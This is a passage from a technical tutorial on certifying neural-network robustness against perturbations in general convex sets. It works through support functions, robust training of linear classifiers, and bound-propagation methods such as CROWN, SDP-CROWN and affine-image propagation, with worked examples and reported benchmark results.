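The last row is optimal, because the perturbation (−0.2, 0) lies in C and causes a drop of exactly 0.4. A verifier that stopped at either of the other rows would still issue a sound certificate, but stopping the original maximisation early is not safe. For example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) also lies in C and causes a drop of 0.3, and a verifier that took this for the worst drop would overstate the scale as 3.33.

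Numerical solvers usually satisfy the equation Σ_k z_k·a_k = g only approximately. If C lies inside a known box, we can repair the bound by setting any negative z_k to zero, computing the leftover r = g − Σ_k z_k·a_k, and adding the box's support function at r to the bound. This covers the missing term r·d.

An ellipsoid cut by a box leads to a second-order cone programme, which resembles a linear programme but can also limit the Euclidean length of a linear expression. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial handle intersections with the same splitting rule that the table of combinations gives. For an ellipsoid with matrix Σ and radius r and a box from −a_i to b_i, any split g = u + v gives the bound

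r√(uᵀΣu) + Σ_i max(b_i·v_i, −a_i·v_i).

In the earlier example of a disc with |d1| at most 0.5, the rough guess u = (0.5, 1), v = (0.5, 0) gives an upper bound of 1.368, close to the true maximum of 1.366.

Maximising g·d over a ball cut by a box does not require a general solver. If the corner of the box that maximises g·d lies inside the ball, that corner is the solution. Otherwise, the solution is g/λ with each coordinate clipped to the box, where λ is a positive number chosen by bisection so that the clipped vector has length r. This gives the correct maximiser in the disc example because the clipping comes before the length is fixed.

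Ben-Tal and colleagues extend the approach to sets described by more general cones and by smooth convex constraints. The dual bound equals the true maximum under mild conditions, such as when some point satisfies the constraints strictly. Without such conditions the bound may be loose, but it remains sound.

### Two ways to search for an attack

When an attack on a nonlinear classifier moves d outside C, a projection replaces d with the nearest point of C. Instead of projecting, the Frank–Wolfe method takes a linear maximisation step. It finds the point of C that would be worst if the margin were linear, and moves d part of the way towards it. The new d is always in C because it lies on a segment between two points of C.

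For a linear classifier, one full linear maximisation step finds the worst perturbation. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) shows this for l-infinity balls. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by the full allowance in the harmful direction, is optimal for these sets, so repeated projected steps do not improve on it.

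Projection also comes arbitrarily close to the worst case if the step is long enough. Projecting s·g onto C maximises g·d − ‖d‖₂²/(2s) over d in C, and the second term vanishes as s grows. If every point of C has Euclidean norm at most R, the drop at the projected point is within R²/(2s) of the worst drop.

The two steps can differ greatly in cost.

| Set C | Linear maximisation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
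| Box | pick one limit per coordinate | clip each coordinate |
| l2 ball | rescale g | shrink d if it is too long |
| l1 ball | find the largest coordinate of g | find a threshold, typically by sorting |
| Ellipsoid | multiply g by Σ and rescale | solve an equation in one unknown, usually after decomposing Σ |
| Hull of K points | compare K products g·v_k | quadratic programme over K weights |
| Minkowski sum | maximise over each part separately | optimise both parts together |
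| Polytope from inequalities | linear programme | quadratic programme |

A quadratic programme minimises a quadratic function, here the squared distance, under linear constraints. Linear maximisation takes less computation than projection for hulls and sums. Projection is better when C is unbounded, because g·d may then have no maximum, while the nearest point always exists. If only the first feature has limits, for example, projection clips that feature to those limits.

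### Training against the set

Robust training chooses w and b to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training sample. Let the labels y_i be +1 or −1, so that sample i has margin y_i(w·x_i + b), and let the loss h be a function that never increases as the margin grows. The worst loss then occurs at the lowest margin. For an attacker limited to a norm ball of radius ε, the loss on sample i is

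h(margin of sample i − ε‖w‖*),

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the support function of the norm's unit ball. Training against perturbations therefore puts a penalty on large weights inside the loss. For a general C, the same argument subtracts σ(−w) from the margin of each positive sample and σ(w) from that of each negative one. In the asymmetric box with w = (2, −1), these penalties are 0.5 and 1.3.

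Ordinary regularisation adds the penalty outside the loss instead. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this too amounts to training against perturbations, but under a different budget. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0). In their theorem, the attacker has one budget for the entire training set. The attacker can spend it all on any one sample, moving that sample by any d in C. Other allowed attacks may divide the budget, moving sample i by α_i times a point of C, where the α_i are non-negative and sum to 1. For every w and b, the worst total loss then equals

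σ(w) + the total hinge loss on the unperturbed samples.

The theorem requires that C contain zero and that σ(w) be finite and equal to σ(−w) for every w. It also requires non-separable data, meaning that every linear classifier misclassifies at least one training sample. When C is a norm ball, σ(w) is the familiar norm penalty.

The proof uses both requirements. The hinge loss rises by at most the amount by which the margin falls, so dividing the budget among samples can raise the total by at most σ(w). The attacker reaches that amount by using the whole budget on a misclassified sample, whose loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls. On separable data there may be no such sample, and the formula is then only an upper bound. For instance, if every margin is at least 2 and σ(w) is 0.5, the worst total loss stays at zero while the penalised loss is 0.5. Symmetry makes the class of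 the misclassified sample irrelevant. In the asymmetric box, using the budget on a misclassified positive sample adds 0.5 to the loss, and using it on a misclassified negative one adds 1.3, so no single penalty fits both cases.

A penalty of c‖w‖ accounts for perturbations whose lengths, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c over all N training samples. It does not certify that a new input can withstand a perturbation of length c, which one still has to check by computing the critical scale. An attacker who can perturb each sample by up to c could make perturbations totalling Nc, and Xu and colleagues consider training against that much noise too conservative. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu* (2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem about nonlinear kernels in the appendix of their paper. Nothing else in their paper depends on that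 theorem, so the counterexample does not affect the linear result.

For separable data, the linear classifier that keeps every training sample correct over the largest possible ball is the one with the smallest dual norm ‖w‖* among those that give every sample a margin of at least 1. The ball's radius is the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖*, so when that margin is fixed at 1, the radius is 1/‖w‖* and is largest when ‖w‖* is smallest. The result comes from work on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates it for norms.

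An asymmetric C changes this only slightly. Fix w and let G be the gap between the classes, meaning the smallest w·x_i among positive samples minus the largest among negative ones. At scale t, the positive samples need a margin above t·σ(−w) and the negative ones a margin above t·σ(w). A suitable constant b exists exactly when G exceeds the sum of the two, so the largest scale is

G / (σ(w) + σ(−w)).

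The best w therefore depends only on the total width of C along w, and the asymmetry affects only the threshold. With w = (2, −1), the asymmetric box has width 1.8. A gap of 3.6 gives a scale of 2 and puts the threshold 1.0 from the nearest positive sample and 2.6 from the nearest negative one.

Faghri and colleagues also show that the training algorithm can determine the norm without an explicit penalty. On separable data with an exponential loss, suitably small steps and no separate constant b, gradient descent converges to the direction that is most robust in the l2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, does the same for the l-infinity norm, and sign gradient descent does so for the l1 norm. These results hold in the limit of training, and a finite run may fall short.

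The choice of penalty matters in practice. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained support vector machines with five penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files, then attacked them with full knowledge of the weights. The attacks aimed to change as few words or keywords as possible, which corresponds to an l1 budget. As the theory predicts, the classifiers trained with a penalty on the largest weight, ‖w‖∞, performed best as the number of changes grew. Each experiment used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half of them for testing, and the results were averaged over five repetitions.

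Demontis and colleagues also measured how evenly each classifier spread its weights, expecting even weights to be safer. On the PDF data, one classifier had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but resisted the attack better. They explain that the attacker could only add keywords, while their measure treats additions and removals alike. If keyword counts can only rise, by at most r in total, the support function gives a worst-case drop in a malicious file's score of r times the size of the most negative weight, or zero if no weight is negative. Positive weights don't affect this drop, however uneven they are.

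### Solving the training problem efficiently

Robust training of a linear model is a convex problem if h is convex, so in principle a general solver can find the best weights. But general solvers are slow when there are many features, and the methods used in deep learning converge slowly because the norm penalty has kinks where its gradient jumps. Ribeiro and colleagues replace the penalty with an extra variable s and minimise the average of h(margin − s) subject to s ≥ ε‖w‖*. Raising s can only increase the loss, so s can take its lowest allowed value, which gives the same solution as before. The loss is now smooth, and the kinks appear only in the constraint, which the algorithm enforces by projection.

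This projection acts on the weights and s during training, unlike the projection onto C that an attack uses. For p features, the number of operations it takes is proportional to p against l2 attackers and to p log p against l-infinity attackers. After k steps, the accelerated version has an error bound proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original problem. Making the bound 100 times smaller takes 10 times as many steps with the accelerated version and 10,000 times as many with gradient descent.

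Their most striking timing result comes from a related solver for regression, where the model predicts a number rather than a class. When they used whole-genome data to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines, their solver finished in under five minutes, while the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day.

The classification solver handles two classes and l2 or l-infinity balls. For a general C, the constraint becomes s ≥ σ(−w) for positive samples, and a second variable must be at least σ(w) for negative ones. Both constraints are convex, but the method stays fast only if projecting onto them takes little compute. A change of coordinates reduces an ellipsoid to the l2 case, and a polytope with few vertices gives a short list of linear constraints. Ribeiro and colleagues leave a joint formulation for several classes to future work.

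## Bounding a deep network over the set

The margin of a ReLU network is not linear in the perturbation, so a single evaluation of the support function no longer gives the worst case. Bound propagation instead constructs a linear function that lies on or below the margin everywhere in x + C. The minimum of this function over the set is a lower bound on the margin, and the support function gives that minimum just as it does for a linear classifier. The hard part is finding a linear function that stays close to the margin.

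### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer computes the sum z = w·x + b before applying the ReLU. A perturbation d changes this sum by w·d, which lies between −σ(−w) and σ(w). The limits are therefore

l = w·x + b − σ(−w) and u = w·x + b + σ(w),

and the unit's output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). In the next layer, a sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a lower bound on the margin.

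In the running example, both sums equal 1 at x, and their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The support function of the box is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 at both weight vectors, so each sum lies between −0.6 and 2.6 and each output between 0 and 2.6. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 3 − 2.6 − 2.6 = −2.2, which is negative and so does not certify the prediction.

The bound is so low because it is computed as if both units could output 2.6 at once. The first unit reaches 2.6 only at d2 = 1.5 and the second only at d2 = −1.5. The two sums always add up to 2 + 2d1, which is at most 2.2, but the intervals don't include this constraint.

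### The triangle relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its sum. In Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, the output y of a unit with l < 0 < u only has to satisfy three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always active or always inactive and needs no approximation.

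With a triangle for each unit that can switch, minimising the margin over a box becomes a linear programme. Its feasible outputs form a convex set, the "outer polytope" of the title, which contains every output the real network can produce on the box. The programme has at least one variable per unit, and Wong and Kolter consider it impractical to solve for each image and each rival class. They use its dual instead, because any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound, as in the linear case. They show that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution. This is fast enough to do during training, and they used the bound to train a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven test error below 5.8% under l-infinity perturbations of radius 0.1.

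### Back-substitution

The same kind of bound has a more direct derivation, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call CROWN. For each unit that can switch, it needs one line above the ReLU and one line below it. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is y = az for some slope a between 0 and 1. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

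1. Write the margin against one rival class as a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is never larger than the margin.
3. Write out each sum in terms of the outputs of the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

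In the running example, both outputs have the coefficient −1, so both take the upper line. With l = −0.6 and u = 2.6, this line is y = 0.8125z + 0.4875. Substituting it twice gives

m ≥ 3 − 0.8125(z1 + z2) − 0.975 = 0.4 − 1.625d1,

because z1 + z2 = 2 + 2d1. The large perturbation d2 has cancelled out. Over the box, d1 is at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.1625 = 0.2375, and the input is certified.

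The true minimum is 0.4. The margin in this example is a constant minus two convex functions, so it is concave and attains its minimum over the box at a corner. The margins at the four corners are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6.

The same procedure works for other activation functions if one can find a line above and a line below each function. Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords to do this for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and report that it takes about 20% more computation than for ReLU.

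### Where the set enters

Back-substitution ends with coefficients g and a constant h such that m(x + d) ≥ g·(x + d) + h for every d in C. Zhang and colleagues minimise the right-hand side over an lp ball of radius ε, which subtracts ε times the dual norm of g. Wong and Kolter likewise note that changing the norm changes only the dual-norm term of their formula. Neither argument depends on the set being a ball. For any bounded C, the smallest value of g·d is −σ(−g), so

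minimum margin over C ≥ g·x + h − σ(−g).

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes verifiers of this general form, which minimise a linear bound over a convex input region.

The set also affects g and h, because the lines depend on the limits l and u of every hidden unit. To compute these limits, the verifier treats each unit's sum as the network's output and runs back-substitution twice, once for the sum and once for its negative. It works layer by layer, since each layer's limits depend on those of earlier layers. A complete certificate therefore evaluates the support function twice per hidden unit and once per rival class.

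Suppose a tool accepts only l-infinity balls. We then replace the box in the running example with the square |d1| ≤ 1.5, |d2| ≤ 1.5. Each sum now ranges from −2 to 4, and back-substitution gives m ≥ −1 − (4/3)d1. The table compares the results.

| Set used for the hidden units | Set used in the last step | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Box | 0.2375 |
| Square | Box | −1.13 |
| Square | Square | −3.00 |

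The second row is sound for the box because the lines are valid on the whole square, but using the right set only in the last step recovers just part of the loss.

Evaluating σ takes little computation for boxes, norm balls and ellipsoids with a known Σ. For a polytope given by inequalities, each evaluation requires solving a linear programme, so a certificate takes two per hidden unit. The largest network discussed below has about 65,000 neurons, including its inputs, and would need roughly 125,000 linear programmes per image. Each involves only the input features and the inequalities of C, so it is much smaller than a linear programme for the whole network.

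A faster option is to find the tightest box around the polytope, bound the hidden units over that box, and use the polytope itself only in the last step. Finding the box takes two linear programmes per input feature. They need solving only once, because scaling C scales the box by the same factor. As the table shows, using the box may lose much of the benefit of the exact shape.

### Choosing the slopes

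Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but the choice can determine whether an input is certified. Wong and Kolter set a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 units per layer, CROWN's certified radii were 26% larger on average for each of the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. CROWN took about 20 seconds per image on one processor core, less than twice as long as Fast-Lin.

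The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. Take a margin of 0.5 + ReLU(d) − 0.25d, where d is a single number between −1 and 1. Replacing ReLU(d) with the lower bound ad, where a is between 0 and 1, gives the linear bound 0.5 + (a − 0.25)d, whose minimum is 0.5 − |a − 0.25|. CROWN's rule sets a = 1, which gives a minimum of −0.25 and fails to certify. The line parallel to the upper bound has a = 0.5 and gives 0.25. The best choice is a = 0.25, which gives the true minimum of 0.5.

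α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and others introduced in 2021, therefore adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The slopes stay between 0 and 1 at every step, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops. Adjusting them makes no difference in the running example, because both units use only their upper lines. Even with the best slopes, a bound of this kind cannot exceed the minimum of the linear programme built from the same triangles.

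### Searching for the critical scale

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the worst drop gives the critical scale. This does not work with a linear bound on a network, because the bound is valid only for the set over which it was computed. In the running example, the bound at scale 1 is 0.4 − 1.625d1, and its worst drop over the box is 0.1625. Dividing 0.4 by 0.1625 gives a scale of 2.46, almost twice the true critical scale of 1.25.

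When C grows, the bounds l and u move apart, the triangles get bigger and the coefficients change. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search that recomputes all the bounds for each radius. For a general C, the bisection over t also has to recompute them at each value of t.

In the running example, each sum ranges from 1 − 1.6t to 1 + 1.6t. The interval bound on the margin is 1 − 3.2t, which is positive for t below 0.3125. For t up to 0.625, neither unit can switch, and back-substitution gives the exact minimum, 1 − 0.2t. Above 0.625, the triangles give a lower bound of 1.9375 − 1.7t, which is positive up to about 1.14.

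| Scale t | Range of each sum | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 to 1.48 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 1.80 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | −0.60 to 2.60 | −2.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | −0.76 to 2.76 | −2.52 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | −0.92 to 2.92 | −2.84 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

At scale 1.2 the set is still safe, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it. Splitting the problem into cases by which units are active, as exact verifiers do, would close the gap.

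### How a ball loses its shape inside the network

The triangle for each unit depends only on that unit's limits. Together, the limits of a layer describe a box, even if C is a ball or an ellipsoid. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that this box can be much larger than the set it encloses. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius ρ has corners √n·ρ from its centre, and √n is about 55 for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

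A two-dimensional example shows how the box weakens a certificate. Let the function to bound be −ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where (z1, z2) lies in the disc of radius 1 around zero. Each sum ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is y = 0.5z + 0.5, and substituting it gives

−0.5(z1 + z2) − 1.

The constant −1 is lower than it has to be. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the function equals −0.5(z1 + z2) − 0.5(|z1| + |z2|). On the square, |z1| + |z2| can reach 2, but on the disc it is at most √2, so the constant can be −0.71 instead of −1. The minimum of the lower bound over the disc is then −1.41, which is the true minimum of the function, while the triangles give −1.71. In n dimensions, the sum of the |z_i| reaches n on the box but only √n on the ball, so the constant improves by a factor of √n.

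Solving the linear programme exactly would not help here, because its minimum over the disc is also −1.71. The triangles treat z1 and z2 separately, but the improvement comes from limiting them jointly.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN finds but computes a better constant. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, which optimises over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues and can represent limits on several units at once. Earlier semidefinite verifiers used about n² variables for a layer of n units and took time roughly proportional to n³. According to Chiu and colleagues, they are impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer.

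Suppose a layer's sums z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ, and let c be the coefficients of its outputs. For chosen slopes g, we need a constant h such that c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h on the whole ball. Chiu and colleagues derive h from a semidefinite programme, but there is a more elementary way to reach their formula. Take any λ > 0. Inside the ball, the expression

½λ(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − ρ²)

is zero or negative, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z cannot raise the value. After the addition, the function splits into a separate term for each unit. Each term is a quadratic for z_i ≥ 0 and another quadratic for z_i ≤ 0, and both have simple minima. Adding up the minima gives

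h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + (1/λ)·Σ_i φ_i²], where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

Every λ > 0 gives a sound constant, so gradient ascent can optimise λ along with the slopes. When the ball is centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the best λ gives the best possible constant for those slopes. For other centres, they rely on experiments.

From the first hidden layer on, the verifier needs a ball that contains all possible sums. Chiu and colleagues multiply the radius by the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product grows quickly if the norms are much larger than 1. They therefore retrained all nine test networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the input.

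The SDP-CROWN experiments used the first 200 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with l2 perturbations. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with 2.47 million parameters and a radius of 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%. An attack gave an upper limit of 72.5% for any sound method. Simply multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers to bound the change in the margin certified 47.5%, partly because the networks were trained to make that product small.

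Another verifier, LP-All, uses the exact l2 ball at the input and solves linear programmes to find the tightest bounds on each unit that the triangle relaxation allows. On a small convolutional network for MNIST with radius 0.3, it certified 10% of the images and took about 36 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 81.5% and took 12 seconds per image. As in the disc example, solving the triangle relaxation more precisely recovers little of what is lost by treating the units separately.

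SDP-CROWN was not the best method on every network. On a small fully connected MNIST network with radius 1, it certified 32.5% of images, while the best verifier that splits the problem into cases certified 41%. A full semidefinite method certified 53%, just below the upper limit of 54%, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

### Keeping the directions of an ellipsoid

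A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that usually lies at an angle to the coordinate axes. SDP-CROWN can also use ellipsoids, alone or intersected with the box of limits, but only if their axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and these can fit poorly. Suppose the input set is the disc of radius 1 and two units have weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). Their weighted sums are always nearly equal, so the possible pairs of sums form a thin ellipse with semi-axes of 1.42 and 0.14. The axis-parallel ellipse that SDP-CROWN would put around it has semi-axes of 1.41 and 1.44, so it is about ten times too wide in the thin direction.

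*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of sums with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from using a linear function that is lower than necessary on that simpler set. The box in α-CROWN causes geometric loss but no functional loss. SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss, but it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which are not always the best ones for an ellipsoid.

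Their new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses both. It optimises the slopes g freely and requires the sums to have the form Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. In the first hidden layer, this describes an ellipsoidal input set exactly. In later layers, the errors from earlier layers remain, but multiplying by W adds no further error.

To use this condition, choose a weight λ_j > 0 for each unit, add ½Σ_j λ_j(z_j − ẑ_j)² to c·ReLU(z) − g·z, and subtract it again. With the added term, the function splits by unit as before. The subtracted term must then be bounded over all allowed inputs. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the previous ellipsoid's semi-axes and Λ the diagonal matrix of the weights λ_j. The largest value of the subtracted term is half the largest eigenvalue of

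M = D·Wᵀ·Λ·W·D.

Handling this eigenvalue exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite programme at every step. The method instead uses an upper bound based on scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers s_i, no eigenvalue of M exceeds

the maximum over i of M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (s_j/s_i)·|M_ij|.

This bound is close to the largest eigenvalue when the off-diagonal entries are small, and the method adjusts the s_i to tighten it. The original SDP-CROWN uses a cruder bound, the largest λ_j times the squared spectral norm of WD. For the two units above with weights λ of 1 and 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 1.10. The new bound gives 1.12 even with every s_i equal to 1, while the original SDP-CROWN bound gives 2.02.

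Convolutional layers suit this approach because two pixels can have a nonzero entry in M only if some convolution window covers both. Most of the matrix is therefore zero, and a graphics processor can compute the remaining entries in parallel.

### Results on networks without Lipschitz training

Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on five networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. The product of the layers' spectral norms ranged from 325 to 1,132 in these networks, compared with 0.79 to 5.13 in the nine retrained networks. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent against l2 perturbations. "Best earlier" is the highest figure among the earlier methods they compared, including two that split the problem into cases. The last column is the upper limit on certified accuracy, found by attacking the network.

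| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Best earlier | Affine-image | Affine-image with case splitting | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
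| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The reported gains of 17% to 57.5% are differences in percentage points between the affine-image and "best earlier" columns. With case splitting, the gains are 27 to 63.5 points. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the new method took 21 to 25 seconds per image without splitting, about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. Multiplying the spectral norms certified no images on any of the five networks.

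These experiments impose the affine-image condition only on the first layer, where it is exact. Comparing partial versions of the method suggests that free slopes, the affine image and the optimised s_i each improve the bound on these networks. On the nine retrained networks, where Chiu and colleagues kept the balls from the earlier method, the gains over SDP-CROWN were smaller, at 2 to 11.5 points.

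The result matters because training a network for a small Lipschitz constant can reduce its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks CNN-A and CNN-A-Adv have the same layers, but CNN-A, which was trained this way, classified 62% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 70.5% for CNN-A-Adv. All five networks in the table are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so the experiments do not show how the gains carry over to deeper networks.

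### Other norms and other sets

Chiu and colleagues extend the affine-image bound to lp balls for every p from 1 to infinity, but they report no experiments for p other than 2. Here r_i denotes the quantity inside the maximum above, or zero if that quantity is negative. For p up to and including 2, the bound uses the largest r_i. For p above 2, it uses the lq norm of the r_i with 1/q = 1 − 2/p, which for l-infinity is their sum. For p below 2, the bound is sound because the lp ball lies inside the l2 ball, but it does not account for the difference in size between them. The last step at the input still uses the correct dual norm.

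Several sets that are not norm balls fit the same formulas after a small change:

- An asymmetric box is a symmetric box around a different centre, and the theorem allows any centre.
- For an ellipsoid with matrix Σ, the allowed perturbations are r·Σ^(1/2)·u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, so one can replace the first weight matrix W with W·Σ^(1/2). The product is usually dense, which removes the speed advantage of convolutional layers.
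- For the convex hull of K points, the subtracted term is a convex function of the perturbation, so its maximum is at one of the points. Evaluating it K times gives the exact value, with no need for an eigenvalue bound.

Maximizing the subtracted term over a polytope given by many inequalities is hard. A verifier can instead use an enclosing box or ellipsoid for that term and keep the polytope for the last step. The affine-image method currently supports only ReLU networks, whereas CROWN's lines also work for other activation functions.

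## Where linearity and convexity fail in deep networks

Bound propagation keeps its linear functions on or below the margin, but simpler shortcuts lack this guarantee. Treating the network as linear around the input can certify an unsafe input, and so can assuming that robustness on a set carries over to its convex hull. Convex relaxations are sound, but even the tightest relaxation of every layer fails to certify some safe inputs.

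### The tangent plane

Linearisation replaces the margin with its tangent plane at the unperturbed input and then uses the formulas for a linear classifier. In the running example, both units are active at x = (1, 0), so the tangent plane is 1 − 2d1. The plane drops by at most 0.2 over the box, which gives a critical scale of 5, whereas the true value is 1.25.

| Scale t | Minimum of the tangent plane over tC | True minimum margin |
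|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| 5 | 0 | −6.00 |

At scale 2, the worst perturbation is (0.2, 3), which moves the input to (1.2, 3). The first unit outputs 4.2 and the second is off, so the margin is −1.2, whereas the plane predicts 0.6.

The plane matches the margin exactly until a unit switches off. While both units are active, a change in d2 raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the margin stays the same. When |d2| exceeds 1 + d1, one unit is off and can fall no further while the other keeps growing, so the changes no longer cancel. The gradient at x does not show this because its d2 component is zero.

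The plane still gives a sound certificate if we check where the first unit switches. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, restate a theorem from their earlier work with Maksym Andriushchenko that compares the distance from x to the nearest point where a unit switches with the distance from x at which the plane reaches zero. If the plane reaches zero first, or at the same distance, that distance is the exact robust radius. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest switch is a lower bound on the radius.

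Their formulas use dual norms, and replacing these with support functions extends the formulas to any bounded C. The region around x in which no unit switches is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each unit. Inside it, the sum of unit j equals z_j + v_j·d, where z_j is its value at x. An active unit stays active throughout tC if t·σ(−v_j) ≤ z_j, and an inactive unit stays inactive if t·σ(v_j) ≤ −z_j. The largest t that satisfies all these conditions is the switching scale. In the running example, it is 0.625, the scale up to which back-substitution was exact. This is a sound lower bound on the true critical scale, which is twice as large.

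Long, thin sets make linearisation less reliable. In a square with the same area as the box, |d1| and |d2| are both at most 0.387, and the worst drop of the plane and of each unit's sum is 0.775. The plane therefore reaches zero at scale 1.29, just as the first units switch, and the linear estimate is exactly right. Stretching the square into the box reduces the plane's worst drop to 0.2, because the plane is flat along d2, but increases each sum's worst drop to 1.6. The estimate becomes more optimistic while the region in which it holds shrinks relative to the set. The same can happen whenever a defender allows large changes in features that seem to have little effect at x.

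The tangent plane is guaranteed to be a lower bound everywhere only if the margin is convex, and some certification methods use networks designed to have this property. In the running example the margin is concave, so the plane lies on or above it and may overestimate the critical scale but never underestimates it. The margin of an ordinary network is neither convex nor concave, so the plane may lie above the margin in one direction and below it in another.

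Another way to repair the estimate is to subtract an allowance for the plane's error. Let g be the gradient of the margin at x, and let E be the largest value of |m(x + d) − m(x) − g·d| over C. Then

minimum margin over C ≥ m(x) − σ(−g) − E.

In the running example at scale 1, the largest error is 0.6, at (−0.1, 1.5) and its mirror image. The bound is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, which certifies the box. However, finding E requires another nonlinear optimisation over the same set. A search that misses the worst point underestimates E, and the resulting certificate may be wrong.

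### How linear trained networks are

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured E for the training loss instead of the margin. They adversarially trained large CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity perturbations of radius 8/255 and used 50 gradient steps to search for the largest error. The error was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Since the loss of a confident correct answer is close to zero, an error of 10 means that the tangent plane barely predicts the loss in the rest of the ball.

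They then trained networks with a penalty on this error. On the larger of their two CIFAR-10 architectures, accuracy fell from 56.44% under a weak attack to 52.81% under the strongest. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture fell from 57.94% to 49.79%. Weak attacks are more informative on a nearly linear network because the gradient points towards perturbations that actually raise the loss.

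A network's linearity can also collapse during training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) studies networks trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that relies on linearity. It measures linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at x and at a random point in the ball. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear function and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

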